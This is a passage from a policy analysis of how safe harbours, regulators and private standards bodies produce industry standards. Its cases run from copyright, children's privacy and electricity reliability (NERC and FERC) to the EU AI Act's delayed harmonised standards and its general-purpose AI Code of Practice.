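The bill would have taken away the services' power to block every measure. A service that ignored a designated measure would have kept its safe harbour against claims for its users' copying, but it would have owed the copyright owner's actual losses or, if the owner preferred, between $200 and $25,000 for each violation, up to $150,000 in total. Repeated violations could have cost much more.

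The bill might have discouraged voluntary agreement. It kept the old rule that a service could lose its safe harbour if it didn't accommodate a measure the two sides had agreed. A service would therefore risk more by breaking an agreed standard than by breaking a government one, and might sensibly wait for the government's. A legislature that wants firms to agree on a standard should normally make the one it would impose less attractive to them than the one they could negotiate.

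The International Center for Law & Economics called the bill a promising framework with some ambiguities and shortcomings. Many technology groups opposed any government process for choosing measures, arguing that rules would soon be out of date. Congress didn't pass the bill.

Since then the Supreme Court has reduced the value of the safe harbour. In the *Cox* decision that overturned the $1 billion verdict, the court held that a provider is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Knowing that a customer is infringing isn't enough. Two justices objected that internet providers now have little reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions. The law firm Perkins Coie expects most services to keep meeting them for the extra security (*Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability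 for Service Providers*).

If the ruling cut the expected damages in the earlier example from 100 to 10, a service would still lose nothing by refusing to agree. If the law instead withheld protection until the sides agreed, the service would now accept a measure only if it cost at most 9.6. A court can therefore remove much of a safe harbour's incentive by reducing the damages firms expect, even if the text of the safe harbour stays the same.

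### Children's privacy

Congress designed its other safe harbour of 1998 differently. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires websites and apps for children under 13 to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes the detailed rule and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. Under the safe harbour, anyone, including an industry group, may submit guidelines. If the FTC approves them, a company that follows them counts as complying with the rule.

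The guidelines must give children roughly the same protection as the FTC's rule, or more. The organisation behind them must also independently check whether its members follow the guidelines and discipline those that don't. The FTC has 180 days to decide on each application.

This arrangement produced guidelines quickly. The rule took effect in April 2000, and by mid-2001 the FTC had approved three programmes. One came from the Children's Advertising Review Unit, which the advertising industry had set up in 1974, and another from the video game industry's ratings board. The FTC had approved seven programmes by the end of 2014, and six remained in 2025.

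Each organisation could apply for approval on its own, without persuading its rivals or critics. Before joining a programme the FTC had approved, a company got no legal protection and had to obey the FTC's rule, so it would have gained nothing by blocking the guidelines.

But the private bodies that wrote these guidelines could adapt a children's privacy rule that officials had already written, and they had little reason to go beyond it. The case is good evidence that a safe harbour can lead private bodies to write guidelines, but much weaker evidence that they would solve a problem the regulator had not solved.

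Few companies seem to have joined, though the total is hard to establish because the FTC didn't require programmes to publish member lists until 2025. In *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018), Irwin Reyes and colleagues ran automated tests on 5,855 popular free children's Android apps and found that most appeared to break the privacy law. They could identify only a few hundred certified apps, and possible violations were common among those too. The tests recorded what data the apps sent and to whom, which doesn't prove a violation in court.

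Low membership is unsurprising, because a company that joins pays fees and submits to regular checks, while one that stays out can just follow the rule. The FTC usually brings only a handful of children's privacy cases a year, so even a careless company may not think it needs protection.

Officials have also found serious weaknesses in how programmes checked their members. In 2014 the privacy certifier TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 after the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews across its certification business, which also covered sites not aimed at children. In 2017 it paid New York $100,000 over claims that it hadn't properly checked children's websites for tracking software. In 2021 Aristotle International became the first organisation to leave the approved list, after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members adequately.

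It took two decades for any programme to lose its place, which supports the earlier doubt that officials would revoke the licences of Ball's private certifiers. The programmes share the certifiers' conflict of interest, since the companies they check pay them.

The FTC's 2025 rule is meant to improve this supervision. Programmes must now publish lists of the companies they have certified and give the FTC more detail about complaints and discipline. Every three years they must also explain what technology they use to assess their members. These changes should help outsiders find weak programmes. They do little to persuade more companies to join, and the published lists give companies that dislike publicity another reason to stay out.

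### Cybersecurity frameworks that already existed

Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity defence listed frameworks and standards that were already available, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the ISO 27000 family of information security standards, so it didn't require anyone to write a new one. Utah and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2021, although Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages. Texas's AI defence also relies on a framework that NIST had already published.

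NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a useful comparison because companies helped develop it without a safe harbour to protect them from lawsuits. In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to produce it with industry's help within a year. NIST held workshops with companies and published the first version on time, in February 2014. The companies had a government agency to write the text, a deadline and many earlier standards to draw on. They also knew the result would be voluntary, which made it much easier to accept than a binding rule.

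There doesn't appear to be a published estimate of how many companies adopted a framework because of Ohio's law or the ones that followed it. Making one would be difficult because companies don't have to register which framework they use, and insurers and large customers often ask them to use one regardless of the law. A researcher could compare Ohio businesses with similar ones in neighbouring states before and after 2018. But a company with customers across the country may face lawsuits where Ohio's defence doesn't apply, so even a well-designed law in a single state might have little effect.

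In 2024, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a broader version that would have protected companies in substantial compliance with recognised standards. He did so partly because he thought it would encourage them to do the minimum. Nobody seems to have tested this ceiling argument against data on breaches.

### Which features go with results

The cases differ in several ways that could explain their results:

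| Case | Text to start from | Deadline | What applied without agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright, section 512(i) | None named in the law | None | Full protection for services | No standard |
| Children's privacy | The FTC's rule | 180 days, but only for the FTC's decision | The FTC's rule | Seven approved programmes, apparently with few members |
| Ohio's cybersecurity law | Finished frameworks | None | Ordinary liability | No new standard needed; effect on adoption unknown |
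| NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | Earlier standards | One year | Existing law, with no new protection | A voluntary framework, on time |

Private bodies or officials produced a standard when they had a text to start from and firms could not keep full protection by refusing to agree. The cases don't establish which of these features mattered. Section 512(i) lacked a starting text, a deadline and a rule that would apply if talks failed, and the lack of any one of these might explain the different result. It also required agreement between industries that were suing each other, while an applicant under the children's privacy law needed only the FTC's approval.

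The DVD agreement suggests that the starting text may matter less than what firms lose by refusing. The Copyright Office notes that film companies owned major patents for DVD players, which forced other companies to negotiate. Congress modelled its law on an agreement in which one side had strong commercial leverage, but the law left the services free to refuse.

None of these laws took away firms' protection if their industry missed a deadline, so the cases don't test that remedy. The strongest evidence about incentives comes from comparing the two conditions in section 512(i), which apply to the same companies and carry the same reward. Even that comparison is imperfect, because a policy on repeat infringers is easier to write than a technical standard, and courts had more basis for judging such a policy.

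Supporters of safe harbours for AI can still learn from section 512(i). If the law protects developers from the start and requires them only to follow any standard the industry later agrees on, both careful and careless developers will prefer that no standard appears. The Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills, which reward "industry best practices", come close to this design. A legislature could avoid the problem by protecting developers only once an official has approved a specific standard, and by letting one organisation propose a standard without every developer's consent. This would work only if developers feared lawsuits enough to want the protection.

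## Can a regulator that may only approve or send back get the standards it wants?

A regulator that can only approve a standard or send it back can stop a weak draft, but getting a strong one is harder because the regulator depends on the same people to rewrite it. American electricity regulation has worked this way since 2006. A private body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes binding rules to prevent blackouts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC but can't write the rules itself. Covino suggested copying NERC for AI.

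### What section 215 allows

In 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast, utilities formed NERC's predecessor, which relied on peer pressure for decades. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada. Investigators found that companies had helped cause it by breaking NERC's voluntary standards. In 2005 Congress provided for compulsory standards by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, trace how the law has worked since. Both are lawyers at FERC, so they tend to see the arrangement from the regulator's side.

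FERC has three powers over standards:

- It can approve a standard that it finds "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest".
- It can remand a standard, and must do so if it disapproves of any part.
- It can order NERC to submit a new or revised standard on "a specific matter", and can set a deadline.

It must also give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, although it doesn't have to presume that NERC is right. A standard can't require anyone to build new power stations or transmission lines.

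A regulator that can only approve a proposal or send it back cannot accept just part of it. When NERC proposed dropping two requirements from one standard, FERC agreed about one but not the other, and in 2020 it had to send the whole proposal back. Sending a proposal back also leaves the old rule in force, or no rule at all, which may suit the companies that wrote the weak draft.

FERC therefore usually approves a standard and, as a separate step, orders NERC to improve it. NERC first submitted 107 standards. In 2007 FERC approved 83 of them and ordered changes to 56 of those 83. FERC had issued 819 separate directives by March 2016, but by 2025 it had remanded only three proposed standards.

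Approving first gives the public some protection at once, but the improvements still have to go through the industry's committees. NERC had told FERC that most standards would take 12 months and complicated ones 15. The average was nearly 22 months, and after three years NERC had answered only about 15% of the 2007 directives. Companies were also unhappy, because their engineers spent so much time on drafting teams that their ordinary work suffered.

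### How NERC's ballots work

NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) sets out the normal procedure:

1. Anyone may propose a standard. A committee decides whether to start work on it.
2. A team of industry experts writes a draft.
3. NERC publishes the draft for at least 45 days of comments, and members of the ballot pool vote in the last ten.
4. The ballot counts only if at least 75% of the pool responds. The standard passes with two-thirds of the weighted vote.
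5. NERC's board of trustees adopts or rejects the standard. The board can't modify it.
6. FERC decides whether to approve it.

The weighting divides voters into ten segments, including transmission owners, generators and large customers. Every segment with ten or more voters has the same weight. A "no" vote counts against a standard only if the voter explains it.

In one of NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 346 voters favour a standard and 116 oppose it. That is 75% of the votes cast but only 68.6% of the weighted vote, so the standard passes narrowly. One segment cast 240 votes and several cast ten each, but each of these segments carries equal weight. If two voters in a ten-vote segment had switched from yes to no, the weighted result would have fallen to 66.1% and the standard would have failed. The weighting stops the largest segment from outvoting all the others, but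 it also lets two companies in a small segment decide a close ballot.

Drafters may revise a standard and put it to another vote as often as they like, which can take years. The papers for NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) describe a rule that only requires companies to report incidents in which many solar farms or similar plants stop supplying power at once. The existing reporting thresholds were too high to cover these incidents. NERC published a report on one such incident in November 2020 and started work on the rule in 2023. The first draft won 32.34% of the vote. NERC put the final version before its board in June 2026, more than five years after the report.

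### How voters blocked an order from FERC

One of the 2007 directives concerned the ratings that companies give their equipment. A power line can carry only as much as its weakest component allows. For critical facilities, FERC wanted owners to identify that component and say how much more the facility could carry if that component no longer limited it. Some companies objected that this information would help people trade electricity and had little to do with reliability. FERC rejected the objection, and nobody asked for a rehearing.

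NERC's drafting team included the requirement, and in November 2008 the standard won 70.01% of the weighted vote. Some opponents had given reasons, so the rules at the time required a second ballot. In December support fell to 57.37%, and the project ended. The next month NERC's standards committee started again with a draft that left out the requirement. According to NERC's *Ballot Results* (2010), this version passed with 78.15% in a ballot that closed on 18 March 2010.

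On the same day, FERC's *Order Directing NERC to Propose Modification of Electric Reliability Organization Rules* (2010) told NERC to change its procedures. FERC objected that just over a third of the voters could veto an order that NERC had a legal duty to obey. It also worried that a drafting team could write a text that ignored an order and that voters could then approve it. NERC's board would then have to choose between a standard that didn't do what FERC had asked and no standard.

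NERC and several trade associations protested that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards. FERC answered that NERC had to respond but could choose how, and could propose an alternative that worked equally well.

The result was Rule 321, which the commissioners approved in FERC's *Order on Compliance Filing* (2011). If the normal process fails to satisfy a FERC directive, NERC's board can now:

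- send the draft back to the standards committee with instructions;
- have the committee hold a technical conference, revise the draft if necessary and ballot it again within 45 days, in which case 60% support is enough for the board to consider adopting it;
- tell the committee to write a standard that complies, or tell NERC's own staff to do so if the committee fails, and adopt the result after 45 days of public comment without a ballot.

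The ratings requirement won only 57%, so it would have failed even under the 60% threshold. The last option matters most because it removes the voters' veto. But NERC's board, not FERC, can use it, and only after FERC has issued a directive. Voters can still reject a standard on any subject where FERC has issued no directive.

The board first used Rule 321 in 2024, to meet a FERC deadline for standards on how solar, wind and battery plants perform. The threat of the rule may have been enough to make voters cooperate until then, but FERC was also asking for less, and the two explanations are hard to separate. First and Faugust report that FERC issued fewer directives after 2010, and in 2013 it withdrew 41 that it considered unnecessary. By March 2016, NERC had dealt with 773 of the 819 directives.

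### Cold weather, from 2011 to the current rule

In February 2011, freezing weather shut down power stations across the Southwest. NERC began work on a standard to make generators prepare for the cold, but dropped it after a 2013 report in which one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a "low priority" and judged the voluntary guidelines adequate. First and Faugust call this decision perhaps one of NERC's most regrettable missteps. Cold weather disrupted the grid again in 2014 and 2018, and a report found that in 2019 a third of the generator owners and operators surveyed still had no provisions for winter.

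NERC started another project after the 2018 event but had not finished it when a severe freeze hit Texas and nearby states in February 2021. Grid operators had to impose the largest controlled power cuts in American history. In *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, Macey, Welton and Wiseman cite an official Texas estimate of at least 210 deaths and a cost of $80 billion to $130 billion.

| Date | What happened |
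|---|---|
| February 2011 | Freezing weather causes outages in the Southwest |
| 2013 | A NERC committee ranks extreme weather low, and NERC drops its first attempt at a standard |
| February 2021 | The Texas disaster |
| June 2021 | NERC submits its first cold-weather standards |
| August 2021 | FERC approves them without ordering changes |
| February 2023 | FERC approves a second set and orders changes within 12 months |
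| April 2023 | The first set takes effect |
| June 2024 | FERC approves a revised version and orders more changes |
| October 2024 | Duties to protect generators against freezing take effect |
| January 2025 | NERC's board uses Rule 321 to finish the next revision |
| October 2025 | The current version takes effect |

The first standards required each owner to have a plan for cold weather, inspect its equipment every year, train its staff and tell grid operators how cold its generators could get before they failed. These requirements took effect about 12 years after the 2011 outages. Later standards also required owners to fix generators that couldn't withstand a specified temperature.

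The second set shows what the industry was willing to accept. It was vague about which generators it covered. Owners could exempt themselves by declaring a technical, commercial or operational constraint, and nobody had to check the claim. Existing generators had five years to install protection, and an owner's plan for correcting a problem had no deadline. FERC approved the set but told NERC to write objective criteria for exemptions, name someone to review the exemptions, and shorten the timetable. FERC accepted that a generator nobody expected to run in winter might not need protection, but said such exclusions "should be the exception and not the rule".

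FERC had the same legal powers in 2011 as in 2021 and could have ordered a cold-weather standard at any time, but First and Faugust mention no such order before the Texas disaster. NERC's ballots therefore don't explain the first ten years of delay. After the disaster, FERC approved four versions of the standard in just over four years. The deaths had made the subject urgent, and FERC had begun setting deadlines.

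FERC had already shown how quickly the system could work. In April 2013 gunmen damaged a large substation near San Jose, California. The following March, FERC ordered NERC to submit a standard on physical security within 90 days. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November. This standard was easier to agree on, though, because it required owners of the most critical sites to assess threats and make security plans but let them choose the defences.

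### Whether the industry still has reason to write good rules

Macey and colleagues think self-regulation suited the electricity industry of 50 years ago better than today's. Most utilities were then regulated monopolies, which could charge customers for spending on reliability and earn a return on it. They also had reason to monitor their neighbours, because one company's failure could black out a whole region and damage everyone's equipment. Regulators knew whom to blame when something went wrong.

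Competition has weakened these incentives since the 1990s. The cost of the agreed standard (A in the participation condition) was small for a monopoly whose customers paid for it, but a generator that must undercut its rivals may be unable to recover costs such as insulating its pipes. Some companies asked for a way to recover their costs before the cold-weather standards took effect, but FERC said that question was outside the proceeding and that they could raise it elsewhere.

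Macey and colleagues also argue that NERC favours incumbents. Its members know most about large power stations that run constantly, and its standards suit those stations. They think NERC has done too little about batteries, flexible demand and stronger connections between regions, and that its outdated standards help fossil-fuel companies defend market rules that work badly for renewable energy. They want more direct government oversight. The cold-weather case supports their argument about incentives but is weaker evidence of bias against renewables, since most of the generators that failed in 2021 burned gas.

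They accept that expertise remains the best argument for NERC. FERC's treatment of small solar, wind and battery plants shows why. Many of these plants were too small for NERC's rules to cover, but they could endanger the grid if a fault made many of them shut down at once. In 2022 FERC told NERC to bring them under its rules and let it decide which plants to include. NERC's engineers chose plants with a combined capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes, a measure close to megawatts, that connect to the grid at 60 kilovolts or more. NERC estimated that the rules would then cover about 97.5% of such plants on the main grid without extending to local distribution. FERC approved the change in 2024. Its officials could have set the threshold themselves, but they would have needed NERC's data to set it well.

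The record on trees is also encouraging. Branches touching power lines helped cause the 2003 blackout, and a NERC standard now requires owners of transmission lines to manage the vegetation near them. No contact between trees and lines has set off a cascade of failures since 2005. The worst incident since then, in 2007, cut off power to about 40,000 customers. First and Faugust admit that this record could be luck.

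Engineers who work with a rule also know when it is useless. NERC proposed retiring 34 requirements in 2013 and another 72 after a later review, and FERC agreed to all but two. Companies benefit from fewer rules, so such proposals need an outside check, which FERC seems to have provided.

NERC accepts that its process is too slow. Henry, in *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*, links its decision to overhaul the process in 2025 to the trouble it had with standards on winter preparation and solar, wind and battery plants. The board accepted a task force's recommendations in February 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, lists among them a simpler balloting structure, pools of experts for drafting and faster routes for urgent projects. The board wants to put changes to the manual that governs ballots to a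 ballot, so companies that benefit from the present rules will have a vote on replacing them.

NERC can move faster by issuing alerts, which need only its board's approval rather than a ballot. In September 2025 it issued an alert about large data centres, which had been disconnecting from the grid without warning. In April 2026 the board approved a stronger alert listing essential steps for grid companies to take. But an alert is not a reliability standard, and companies mainly have to answer questions about what they have done.

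### Three regulators with different powers

NERC's founders borrowed much of its design from the stock exchanges and other industry bodies that the SEC supervises. But the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of an exchange or of FINRA, a power that FERC lacks.

The SEC's power to change exchanges' rules has limits. In 1988 it changed them to stop exchanges listing companies that took voting rights away from existing shareholders. A federal appeals court struck down the change in 1990, holding that Congress had not given the SEC authority over how companies divide votes among shareholders. The main exchanges adopted a similar policy themselves in 1994 with the SEC's encouragement, so the SEC got roughly what it wanted by persuasion. Its power to change rules probably matters more in private, when an exchange is deciding what to propose, but that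 effect is hard to measure.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can refuse an industry code and write a standard herself if she finds that the code doesn't protect the public well enough. Under the Online Safety Act, which took effect in January 2022, industry associations draft codes for different kinds of online service, and a code becomes enforceable when the Commissioner registers it.

In June 2023 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered five codes on child abuse, terrorism and other seriously harmful material, and refused two. One of the two covered email and messaging, and the other covered a wide range of websites and apps, including online file storage. She thought both did too little to make services detect known images of child abuse. She also asked for changes to the code for search engines, because companies had begun adding generative AI to search since drafting it. She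 registered the new version that September.

Her own standards for the two remaining groups took effect in December 2024. They were less demanding than some companies and privacy groups had feared, because she made clear that services would not have to weaken end-to-end encryption. In 2025 she registered the industry's second set of codes, on pornography and other material unsuitable for children, without having to write any standards. The companies may have learned that she would use her power to write standards, though they may also have found the second subject easier.

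The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can write its own rules for household goods, but the Consumer Product Safety Act requires it to rely on a voluntary standard instead if following that standard would adequately reduce the risk and firms are likely to comply substantially. An industry can therefore avoid a mandatory rule with a voluntary standard that only just meets these conditions.

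The dispute over window blinds shows how long it can take to decide whether a safety standard is good enough. The CPSC estimated that about nine children under five died each year from strangling on the cords. Manufacturers had a voluntary standard from 1996. Consumer groups petitioned for a mandatory one in 2013, and the CPSC began work on a rule in 2015. In 2018 the manufacturers tightened their standard to require that ready-made blinds be cordless or keep their cords out of reach, but they still allowed hanging cords on custom-made blinds.

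The CPSC issued a rule for custom-made blinds in November 2022. The manufacturers sued, and in September 2023 a federal appeals court struck the rule down. The court found that the CPSC had not let the public comment properly on its data, had relied on a faulty comparison of costs and benefits, and had chosen an arbitrary starting date. Meanwhile, the manufacturers had revised their own standard to restrict hanging cords on custom-made blinds starting in 2024. Both of their revisions came after the CPSC had started work on a rule, which suggests that the threat of regulation influenced them even though the rule failed.

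### Does a fallback power make the difference?

| Regulator and subject | What it can do about a weak text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FERC, cold weather | Send it back or order a better one; since 2011 NERC's board can act if voters won't | First duty about 12 years after the 2011 outages |
| FERC, physical security | The same | Approved standard within nine months of the order |
| SEC, shareholder votes | Edit it | Rule struck down after two years; similar industry policy after six |
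| eSafety Commissioner, harmful material | Refuse it and write a standard | All codes and standards in force within three years of the Act |
| CPSC, custom-made blinds | Write a rule if the voluntary standard is inadequate or firms don't follow it | No federal rule; stricter industry standard 11 years after the petition |

In these cases, a regulator's fallback power to write a standard itself doesn't reliably predict how quickly it gets one. FERC got a physical security standard within months although it couldn't write any of it, while the CPSC could write its own rule but spent years failing to keep one in force. The best evidence for a fallback power comes from Australia, where the Commissioner refused two codes and had binding standards in place 18 months later. With only FERC's original powers, she would have had to send the codes back to the same drafters.

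Deadlines seem to matter at least as much. When FERC ordered a standard by a particular date, it got quick results on physical security and a steady series of revisions on cold weather. Public attention matters too, since FERC acted on substations after an attack and on cold weather after hundreds of deaths. The two effects are hard to separate because regulators tend to set deadlines when the public is watching.

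A fallback power gives companies less reason to compromise if they expect the regulator to lose in court, as the SEC and the CPSC both did after imposing their own text. A standard that the industry has written and voted for is probably harder for its members to challenge in court. This is a practical advantage of FERC's position, and a reason for a regulator with a fallback power to use it sparingly.

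The evidence on strictness is more consistent. The second set of cold-weather standards let owners excuse themselves until FERC ordered changes. The two Australian codes lacked duties that the Commissioner's standards then imposed. In both countries the industry's draft was weaker than the rule that replaced it, and the improvement came from a regulator willing to say exactly what was wrong. The Commissioner made the changes herself, while FERC had to ask for them, wait about a year and ask again.

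A body of frontier AI developers would also have fewer voters than NERC, where hundreds of organisations vote and a minority still blocked a federal order. If the body had 12 members and a two-thirds rule, five could do the same. NERC solved this by letting an independent board finish the standard when the voters refuse, which overcomes the veto without requiring the regulator to draft technical rules. This doesn't help if the regulator never orders a standard, as happened for ten years with cold weather.

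## Can standards bodies be made to produce standards for frontier AI?

The European Union orders safety standards from private bodies, much as FERC orders them from NERC, but it can also write a substitute if they fail. Its AI Act of 2024 provides for both and adds a deadline, yet the first AI standard arrived 18 months late. In the United States, no private body has a duty to produce AI standards, and companies have joined a series of voluntary efforts instead.

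### How the EU orders a standard

The European Commission, the EU's executive, leaves most technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The process has five steps:

1. The Commission sends them a request that lists the subjects to cover and sets a deadline.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Experts join it through their national standards body.
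3. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies vote on it.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished text does what the law and the request require.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A company that follows a published standard gets the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities must then prove a breach, whereas the company would otherwise have to show that it complied. Companies may instead ignore the standard and interpret the law themselves, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. The presumption covers only compliance with the AI Act, so it gives much less protection than Ball's safe harbour.

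The European Commission has little control over the drafting. In early 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content. Seven Commission officials attend JTC 21, where they explain the law and point out problems but can't vote.

Article 41 of the AI Act gives the Commission a fallback power. If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text, and no suitable standard is likely to appear soon, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications". A company that follows these gets the same presumption of conformity.

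### Why the first standards were late

In May 2023, the Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. All ten concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps employers choose between job applicants. These systems are mostly applications, although many will run on a frontier model.

CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025. The Commission updated its request that June and gave them until August, which they also missed, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. Two extra months were never likely to be enough, given that the fixed ballots alone take eight months at ISO.

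The Commission was partly to blame. It made the request more than a year before the AI Act was final, so the committee started work while legislators were still changing the law. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each should cover. The committee had two months left to fix them.

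The committee also could not reuse an existing standard on quality management. The Commission considered ISO 42001 but ruled it unsuitable because its purpose and idea of risk differ from the AI Act's. ISO generally defines risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Colorado's original AI Act and Washington's pending bill both reward companies for following ISO 42001. A company could therefore gain legal protection in an American state with a management system that the Commission considers inadequate for European law.

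Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that, in a 2025 survey, more than half of JTC 21's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since a company can pay someone to attend every meeting. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

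The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. It came from a working group led by Small Business Standards, an EU-funded organisation that represents smaller firms. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which covers only quality management. The other standards were still in development.

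### Whether the delay rewarded companies

The original timetable gave companies a reason to want standards quickly. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices a year later, whether or not standards were ready. Without them, a company would have had to work out what the law required and then show that it had got this right.

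Legislators removed that pressure by delaying the dates by 16 months for stand-alone systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for products, to 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) attributes the delay to unfinished standards and to national governments slow to appoint authorities. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun.

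Companies that had done nothing to prepare gained most from the delay. If compliance costs a company 3 units a year (an invented figure), a 16-month delay saves it 4. It may save much more. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the duties apply to a system already in service when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a system in November 2027 could therefore avoid them for years.

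Companies that had already spent the money got nothing back. In the Digi.no article *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a member of JTC 21 wrote that people were asking whether to cancel planned training on the high-risk rules. The writer urged them to continue, arguing that the standards would make compliance clearer but no easier.

It is less clear that companies caused the delay, though they lobbied for weaker rules. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports of pressure from large American and European technology firms. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*, which relays a Politico report, lists Siemens among the main supporters of taking machinery out of the Act. But there appears to be no public evidence that companies deliberately slowed JTC 21, and the committee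 had enough real difficulties to explain its lateness.

Some companies also seem to have wanted the standards. Mark Weir of Check Point, a security software firm, said in ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’* that even well-intentioned organisations struggle to apply broad principles without clear guidance.

Future committees still have a bad incentive, and the Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, would have made it worse. High-risk duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the present dates. Up to that limit, each extra month of drafting would have delayed the duties by a month. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead.

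Fixed dates help only if companies believe they will hold. In July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act's timetable, but four months later the Commission proposed one.

The fallback power had little effect either, because the Commission showed no sign of using it. After both deadlines had passed, it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications, though it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It may have doubted that it could write a substitute faster, or worried about offending a committee whose help it still needed.

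In October 2026 the Commission proposed changing the system for all products. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications and let other standards organisations contribute, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The last change might matter most, because slow committees would face some competition. The aim is to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, which is still longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and the proposal.

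### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and further safety duties for the most capable ones. Article 40 would give developers of these models a presumption of conformity if they followed a harmonised standard (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write such a standard. It relies on a Code of Practice instead.

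The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code. About a thousand companies, researchers, campaigners and others could comment, and developers attended extra workshops, but none had a vote. Work began at the end of September 2024, and the experts published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline but three weeks before developers' duties began. If no adequate code had existed by then, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules.

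The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, a French developer, signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta signed none of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also did not sign.

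xAI objected to everything except the safety chapter. A developer may accept safety commitments more readily than copyright rules because it already does much of what the commitments require, whereas a copyright rule can affect the data it uses to train every model. The Code might have lost xAI's signature if companies had been unable to choose which chapters to sign.

Signing the Code brings a modest legal benefit. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that hasn't signed must show this in some other adequate way. According to the European Parliament briefing, signing does not give a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can give. The Commission has also said that non-signers can expect more requests for information, and it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

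The Commission has been able to enforce these duties against both signers and non-signers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to sign therefore doesn't free Meta from any duty. The main disadvantage of refusing is that Meta has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

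Signing also doesn't protect a developer from claims by people its model injures. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software in products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, contain no exemption for signatories. Europe has in effect combined duties set by government and continuing liability with a text written by independent experts, which is fairly close to what ARI wants for America.

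The EU's two attempts had quite different results:

| | High-risk standards | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | A committee of experts from national standards bodies | 13 experts whom the AI Office appointed |
| How companies could resist | Prolong the drafting, or lobby national bodies before a vote | Comment, or refuse to sign |
| Time to the first finished text | 41 months, for one subject of ten | Just over nine months |
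| What happened to the duties | Legislators postponed them | They began on time |
| Reward for following it | Presumption of conformity | An accepted way to show compliance |

The text with the stronger reward took longer to produce, so the reward can't have been the main influence on speed. The more likely causes are who drafted each text and whether the duties would start without it.

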